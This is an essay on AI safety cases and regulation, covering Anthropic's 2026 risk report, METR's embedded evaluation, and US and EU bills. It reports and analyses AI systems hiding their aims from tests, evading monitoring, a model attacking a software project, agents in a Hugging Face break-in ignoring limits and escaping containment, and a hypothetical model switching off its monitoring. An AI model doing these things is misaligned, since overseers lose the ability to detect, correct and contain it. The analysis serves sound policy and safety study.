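In its next report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for dangerous requests. The company hadn't noticed the gap when it wrote the February report. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but the gap also shows how heavily a confident rating can depend on a safeguard that isn't working as the company believes.

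Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) set out its argument about misalignment as eight claims about Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It distinguished pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear in only some situations.

| Claim | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to evade oversight | Weakness |
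| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behaviour so far |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Motives |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Motives and weakness |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
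| Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong | Completeness |
| The risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Difficulty of tampering |

Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Anthropic has seen no dangerous aims, which is good evidence that there are none if models can't hide what they are doing, but much weaker evidence if they can. The claims about safeguards have a similar weakness. Anthropic expects a misaligned model to try something harmful more than once, mostly where monitoring software can see it, so the company expects to catch at least one attempt and respond. That is plausible for small acts of sabotage, but less so for a model that waits for one good opportunity.

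The third claim comes closest to a finding about motives. Anthropic gives four reasons for it. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make pervasive hidden misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately corrupted training and its knowledge of the training it actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic believes that together the four reasons make it "very unlikely".

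Four moderate reasons to think a model has no hidden misalignment can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 10 per cent, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. Four such pieces bring the chance down to about 0.14 per cent. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model can hide its aims so well that all four pieces would look the same either way. In that case the evidence leaves the chance at 10 per cent, so the overall figure is about 1.1 per cent. That is eight times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model can hide its aims. Anthropic didn't use numbers like these, but it listed among the argument's limitations the possibility that models are better at hiding their aims than it believes.

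In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, which bore directly on the argument. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the incident when it published its report in mid-August. The report also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may well catch mistakes, but it can't be strong evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but he changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst.

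### How fast research was moving

METR found a more serious problem in the section on automated research. If AI speeds up AI research, companies have less time to examine each model before they build the next, and a safety argument goes out of date sooner. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises it as AI plausibly causing progress to reach twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.

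The public version of the August report acknowledged that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

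In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial as a measurement, and Anthropic's public statement was arguably true. But it was misleading, because the company had privately treated the question as close and told the public only its conclusion. Readers of a safety case need to know how close to the limit the engineers think they are.

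METR's own figure is imprecise. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main published analysis, which uses a score combining many benchmarks, gives about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, which it described as a subjective estimate.

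Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the gaps were. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

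Cotra concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met it, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers used to depend on what a company chose to send them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but didn't, and it removed nothing. But readers who see only the reviews a company allows can't tell what any blocked reviews would have said.

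Anthropic announced different terms in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so the company will let outsiders study it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. It also works with other evaluators on more restrictive terms.

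OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR had already tried something similar on a smaller scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning.

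Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that all its authority depends on Anthropic's permission. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

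METR's November findings are good evidence that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, since it publicly contradicted the company on a sensitive question three weeks after the company announced the new terms. But METR still lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, and METR can't stop a release. Embedded evaluators can improve the evidence for an affirmative case, but somebody else has to decide what happens if the case is poor.

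### Arguing from design

Safety engineers also criticize how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues surveyed safety cases for frontier AI and found that most concern the moment of deployment. A developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe because nobody can find a serious problem. Aircraft engineers argue instead from the decisions they made while designing the aircraft. They also run tests, such as firing birds at engines, but these are one part of an argument that starts before construction and continues until the last aircraft retires.

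One proposal is that developers list the hazards before training starts and record what they did about each one. If a model might help people make weapons, for example, the developer could first remove dangerous material from the training data, then train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and then add filters. At each stage, the developer would record how much risk remained and who had accepted it.

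This criticism identifies a real weakness. A case that rests on finding nothing wrong at deployment provides no more evidence than a clean test report, and it is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. Developers have some answers. Wasil and colleagues included evidence about training in their 2024 proposal, and Anthropic's August argument draws on how the company trained its models. But AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's aims, whereas an aircraft designer can usually explain why a design choice makes a wing stronger. AI developers can therefore record every training decision and still not know which ones made the model safe.

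Feakins and colleagues also suggest borrowing the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The principle doesn't demand proof, and it applies to reactors and factories alike. It could still be strict on AI. If a model might endanger everyone, even a very expensive precaution could be proportionate, and a company couldn't stop merely because its rivals had done less.

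### Whether safety cases help people think

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, doubts that asking companies for safety cases improves their reasoning. He worries about the "epistemic effects" (quoted in Feakins et al.). A team that has to argue for safety will look for supporting evidence and may come to believe its own argument. In 2025 he urged companies to publish risk reports instead, in which staff would set out all the relevant evidence, including any that looked bad.

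The Nimrod safety case supports Greenblatt. The engineers were sure the aircraft was safe before they began, and the document they produced made the danger harder to see. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing a bad safety case, which engineers call "paper safety", and that a good one gathers evidence about risk throughout development. They are right about how the method is meant to work, but a company with billions of dollars at stake in a release has a stronger reason to conclude that its system is safe than the Nimrod's engineers had. Intending to use the method properly may not be enough to counter that incentive.

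Calling the document a risk report doesn't remove the temptation either. Anthropic used that name in August and still published a more reassuring sentence about acceleration than the one it wrote privately. An outside reader with access to both versions exposed the difference. A regulator could also pay a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous and compare the two arguments, much as Clymer and colleagues recommended. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, but that history doesn't show that an opposing team is a mistake.

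### Publishing the evidence first

Ajeya Cotra, who also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks the discussion of verifying safety cases has started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. In the August ratings, for example, "low" might mean one in 100 or one in 100,000, so a reader couldn't compare it with the limits discussed for particle colliders.

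Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone attempts certification. Investigators would form hypotheses, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the data as they could. Competitors mostly learn about one another's safety practices from public documents, so publishing would let other companies copy methods that work. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees do from faster development, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge whether the investigators were any good.

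This is more demanding than Anthropic's arrangement, in which evaluators see the sensitive evidence on the public's behalf. In November the public got METR's conclusions without most of the best evidence, which is roughly what Cotra had warned against. She accepts that some removals are unavoidable and that the METR investigators withheld part of their method in the Hugging Face report.

Anthropic's reason for the removals deserves to be taken seriously as more than commercial self-interest. If the details would help other developers speed up, publishing them could make the danger worse, especially if Cotra is right that nobody yet knows how to manage it. But much of the information she wants is about how companies monitor their models and train them to behave well, and they could publish a lot of that without explaining how to build a stronger model. A company that keeps both secret asks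 the public to trust its judgement, or METR's, on the question the safety case was supposed to let others examine.

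## Bills that say who must prove what

An evaluator such as METR can find fault with a company's safety case but can't stop a release, so the company decides whether its own argument is good enough. Legislators can take that decision away from the company, but to do so they have to choose who bears the burden of proof, how strong the evidence must be, and whether it must concern a model's motives or only the harm the model might do.

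None of the main laws and bills would require a developer to verify a model's motives, and none requires certainty. They differ most on what should happen when nobody has good evidence either way.

### SB 1047 and "reasonable assurance"

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than anyone had yet used. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) describes two ways to comply. A developer could certify that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had certain hazardous capabilities, such as substantially helping someone use a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Otherwise, the developer had to secure the model against theft, build in a shutdown mechanism, and follow a written safety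 plan that gave "reasonable assurance" of preventing critical harm.

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. Opponents of the bill argued that no developer could honestly give it, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Weil supported the bill but worried that it would be hard to enforce, because California's attorney general would have to prove that a developer's plan had failed to give reasonable assurance. Weil expected this to be extraordinarily difficult if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time.

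Both objections start from the fact that nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, which hurts whichever side carries the burden of proof. SB 1047 split that burden by requiring developers to vouch for their plans and the state to prove violations.

Weil wanted to avoid the problem by making developers strictly liable, so that they would pay for the harm their models caused however careful they had been. American courts already treat blasting and hazardous waste disposal this way. Nobody would have to prove beforehand that a model was safe, or afterwards that its developer had been careless. But a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it could pay, so Weil also proposed compulsory insurance and punitive damages after near misses. These measures would help with disasters after which courts and insurers still function, but would do much less about a permanent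 loss of control, which most worries people who want motives verified.

In August 2024 Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary test for negligence. The new standard focused on the developer's conduct rather than the result, so a company could meet it by taking as much care as any reasonable company would, even if it didn't know what its model was aiming for. This addressed the complaint that nobody could comply, but it also required less of developers. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

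### Disclosure laws in California and New York

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. Developers of frontier models with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

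SB 53 requires developers to produce evidence but does not set a level of safety that the evidence must establish. A company could publish a framework that tolerated a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, follow it, report everything honestly and still comply with the law, though its critics would know how much risk it had accepted.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than SB 53 by forbidding developers to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an office to oversee developers. Illinois has since passed a law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*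 (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European code of practice

The European Union asks more of developers. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and most large developers signed, though Meta refused. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control.

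The code also covers a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Its examples include misalignment with human intent, collusion with other AI systems, and harmful resistance to having its goals changed. Signatories must test models in ways that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers. No American law in force comes as close to covering motives. Measuring a propensity still falls short of verifying a motive, because the propensity may not carry over to untested situations.

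Each signatory must also say in advance how much risk it will accept, and include a safety margin in case its assessment is wrong. It may go ahead only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office what is effectively an affirmative case, a detailed justification that includes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Letting each company choose its own limit is the weak point, because two signatories could accept very different risks. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, and the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn, but a company doesn't need their approval to release a model.

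### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, rather than an AI safety law. It let the models return on 1 July. Rep. Ted Lieu's office attributed the order to the models' hacking abilities and said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

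An executive order that month had called on companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system resulted anyway.

The department may have had good reasons, given what Mythos 5 did in a British test the following month. But it had published no standard, so Anthropic bore the burden of proof without knowing what evidence would meet it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the models came back because Anthropic had made them safer or because officials had changed their minds. Critics who accuse safety campaigners of setting an impossible standard should object at least as much to an unpublished one.

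### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to give such decisions a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have evaluators examine advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

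The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework so far in *Congress Should Do Something*, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called the override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

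The bill Obernolte introduced in July dealt only with frontier AI, whereas the June draft also covered matters such as workforce training and AI literacy. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

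The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. A court could set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

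The burden of proof therefore falls on the government, but the standard is fairly low. Federal agencies already use the phrase "adequate evidence" when they suspend contractors, where it means enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. "Imminent" may also be less strict than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so on a literal reading the risk must exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might read the definition more narrowly.

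The Secretary could arguably block a model before it had hurt anyone if evaluators had good evidence that it was hiding dangerous aims. With no evidence, the release would go ahead even if people understood very little about the model.

The July text sets a second standard for routine assessments. The largest developers would have to hire government-licensed private evaluators to judge whether their precautions ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the now-or-never rule for risky experiments, this standard leaves out the option of waiting, so a model could pass even if six months of research would make it ten times safer. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

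The procedure would also have been the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might have made an order like the one in June illegal, depending on the government's stated reasons. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

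Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It has the simplest standard for blocking a model, since Hashim and colleagues report that it makes "approval required before one can be released". Independent organisations would do the testing. The developer would carry the burden of proof, as a drug company does, and a model that nobody can assess would stay off the market.

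Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on developers only if a regulator's silence counts as a refusal. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would make government testing compulsory before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the testers couldn't block a model, and that the developer could release it if the testers missed a deadline. Similarly, under America's 1938 drug act, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, so its reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep rejecting the application for thalidomide. Congress removed the automatic approval in 1962.

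The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the government could also limit how fast their capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues write that the ordinary power to block covers a release that seems "unacceptably dangerous".

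The act would also give the government an emergency power to stop models that pose what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". This power would take effect almost at once, while most of the act would wait 18 months. During that time the government would have to identify a danger before it could stop a model. Afterwards the developer would have to meet standards that officials have not yet written, so nobody can say how high the bar would be. Whether the act is open to the objection that an unmeetable standard amounts to a ban depends on what those standards require.

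### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's essays

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model fell short of "high standards of safety", its release should be "blocked or reversed". Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

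In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The thresholds are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

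Anthropic's draft would let a company release a model unless the regulator convinced a judge to block it, whereas an airliner's maker must satisfy the regulator before the plane can carry passengers. The judge would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, objected that the draft didn't also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

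The evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they assessed could pay them. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block. But Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

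Judges are a sensible protection against officials with a grudge, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after June, but it didn't have to ask for all the others as well. The FRONTIER Act also provides for hearings and judicial review, but it lets the government stop a model before they take place. That order matters when people can copy a model, or the model can act, within hours. Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had been advocating since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

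*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei also moved considerably towards his critics, writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

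He also wanted AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him about state laws and liability. But Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", whereas Mowshowitz doubts that careful practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. If Amodei is right, a law that enforces good practice will mostly keep AI safe, but if Mowshowitz is right, a company could obey such a law in full and still lose control of its AI.

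### Cost, vagueness and discretion

Amodei's June essay fairly describes the case against regulating early. Regulators often lack the information they need, and a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules written too soon may impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. For this reason, Anthropic supported only disclosure laws in 2025. Amodei changed his position when he thought the risks were clear enough to target.

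The direct cost of compliance is the weakest objection, because the strictest duties fall on very few companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require private evaluators only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A fine of $1 million a day for a year would come to less than 4 per cent of that spending. Delay could cost far more, especially under an approval system, which holds up every advanced model, including harmless ones. An emergency power holds up only models that raise concerns. Supporters of approval need to argue that the extra time would uncover dangers that an emergency power would miss.

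Opponents also say that companies can't plan around phrases such as "unacceptably dangerous". Courts often apply vague standards. Jurors can decide whether a driver took reasonable care, for example, because they know how careful drivers behave, but nobody has comparable knowledge about superhuman AI. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which argues for licensed private evaluators, concedes that people still can't say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe. It suggests that a market for evaluators could pay for the research needed to work that out.

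That is a reason to let regulators revise their standards, as the SAFE AI Act would, rather than fix a precise number in a statute today.

The complaint about discretion is harder to answer. An official who dislikes a company could withhold approval under the MONITOR Act and call it caution. Supporters can reply that officials already have this power, as they showed in June, and that a statute would at least make them give reasons. This reply is strongest for the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would require written findings, set time limits and rule out other ways to block a model. It is weaker for any law that adds a new blocking power and leaves the old ones in place.

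### Whether the law asks about motives

American laws and bills mostly deal with motives indirectly, through conduct. SB 53 requires developers to report an incident if a model uses "deceptive techniques" against them to get around controls or monitoring, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, companies would have to report every successful experiment on deception. But much of researchers' evidence of deception comes from such experiments.

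Both texts also cover unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. These crimes depend on a person's state of mind, so somebody who takes the wrong coat by mistake isn't a thief. A court might therefore have to decide what a model was trying to do, or else ignore that and imagine a person with the necessary intention doing the same thing.

Other proposals come a little closer. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, would have had officials summarise any "scheming behaviors" that testing revealed. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* contains a draft law by the policy writer Dean Ball that would have developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. Outsiders could compare this specification with what a model does, but it would record the developer's intentions, not the model's.

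The differences matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose testers find that a new model sometimes tries to switch off its monitoring, but it has harmed nobody and its developer can't explain why. Under SB 53, the developer could release the model if its own framework allowed it. A signatory of the European code would have to justify treating the risk as acceptable. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need adequate evidence of a catastrophic risk, and under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge. Only a regulator that must approve the model first, as under the MONITOR Act, could wait until the developer had an explanation. That regulator could in effect demand evidence about motives even if the statute never mentioned them.

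| Text | Who bears the burden | Standard | What the evidence must concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | Developer to vouch for its plan; state to prove a violation | "Reasonable assurance" | Preventing critical harm |
| SB 1047, final version | State to prove a violation | "Reasonable care" | The developer's conduct and the risk of harm |
| SB 53 and RAISE, as amended | Developer to disclose | None for safety; disclosures must be truthful | Risk assessments and incidents, including some deception |
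| EU code of practice | Developer | Risk "acceptable" under its own criteria, with a safety margin | Harm, capabilities and propensities |
| June 2026 export controls | Developer, in practice | None published | Apparently hacking ability |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Government, to block a model | "Adequate evidence" of an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Harm, including from loss of control |
| MONITOR Act | Developer | Approval before release | Whatever the regulator requires for approval |
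| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer for ordinary standards; government for emergency orders | Standards still to be written; "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | Safety, human oversight and pace of development |
| Anthropic's October draft | Government, in court | Foreseeable, imminent risk, judged "without deference" | Harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control |

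## Calls to ban superintelligence or slow its development

The bills before Congress would have officials judge models one at a time. Other proposals would set rules for all AI systems more capable than people before anyone builds one. Some would ban such systems, while others would let development continue more slowly, with outside checks. Sceptics reply that such drastic restrictions also need strong evidence. Nobody can yet show whether superintelligence would be safe, so each proposal is largely a choice about what to do in the meantime.

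### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, published the best-known call for a ban in October 2025. The one-sentence statement, quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, it had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. In 2023, the institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One signatory explained in Asia Times that the new statement called for a global ban, not another temporary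 pause.

The signatories ask for neither proof nor verified motives. Scientists could come to agree that superintelligence would be safe by learning to read an AI system's aims or by finding a reliable way to confine it. Public support depends on consent rather than evidence about safety. People could reject even a perfectly controllable system because it would take their jobs, one of the institute's stated concerns. In a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), Greg Colbourn quoted a poll in which 64 per cent opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. If the 64 per cent meant "proved" literally, they were asking for more than scientific agreement.

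Applying the test of scientific consensus requires deciding how many experts must agree and how small they must think the danger is. Suppose 95 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and the other five put it at 50 per cent. Nearly all of them think catastrophe is unlikely, but the average estimate is about 3.5 per cent, and even the majority's figure is far above what anyone would accept for an airliner.

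Someone would also have to choose the experts. The people who know frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, which keep much of the best evidence private. Governments could appoint a panel like the one that reviews climate science. Yoshua Bengio already chairs an international review of the evidence on AI risks, but governments have not asked it to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence.

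### Precedents in biology

No aircraft maker or drug company had to win a scientific consensus before building its first product. Biologists came closer to setting such a condition in 1974, when leading researchers asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that spliced genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment, without waiting for proof of safety. American authorities later relaxed the rules as experience showed that most of the experiments were harmless.

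The organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing set two conditions very similar to those in the Statement. They called it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. They did not appoint anyone to decide when both conditions had been met. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

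An even closer case is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The scientists argued that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. No laboratory could yet make one.

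These cases undercut the claim that AI is the only technology for which people demand evidence of safety before it is built. They are weaker precedents for a legally binding ban, since the scientists mostly restrained themselves and few companies had much money at stake. Enforcement might be easier for AI in one respect, because training a frontier model requires an enormous data centre, while He Jiankui needed only an ordinary laboratory.

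### Acting before the next warning

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence now. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them not to wait for "another warning shot". Governments might need years to negotiate a ban, so they would have to start before the evidence was conclusive.

In the July break-in at Hugging Face, agents ignored limits and OpenAI failed to contain them. Better security might have prevented that failure, so the break-in doesn't establish by itself that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Supporters of a ban also need to argue that containment will fail against much more capable systems, and that researchers won't learn to give those systems safe motives in time.

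### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, which might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

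Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could do enough, and went wrong in enough ways, for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

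In terms of the threshold formula for risky experiments, Amodei thinks that waiting would now reveal a much larger share of the dangers. That is a good reason to prefer a delay now to one in 2023, but he overstates the contrast. Researchers were already learning from experiments on deceptive models in 2024. His argument could also justify repeatedly postponing a pause, because the next generation of models will always be more informative than the current one, and a company could keep saying that it should wait for that generation before stopping.

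His plan has three steps:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, who check that they follow their safety commitments and help assess both the models and how the companies train them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
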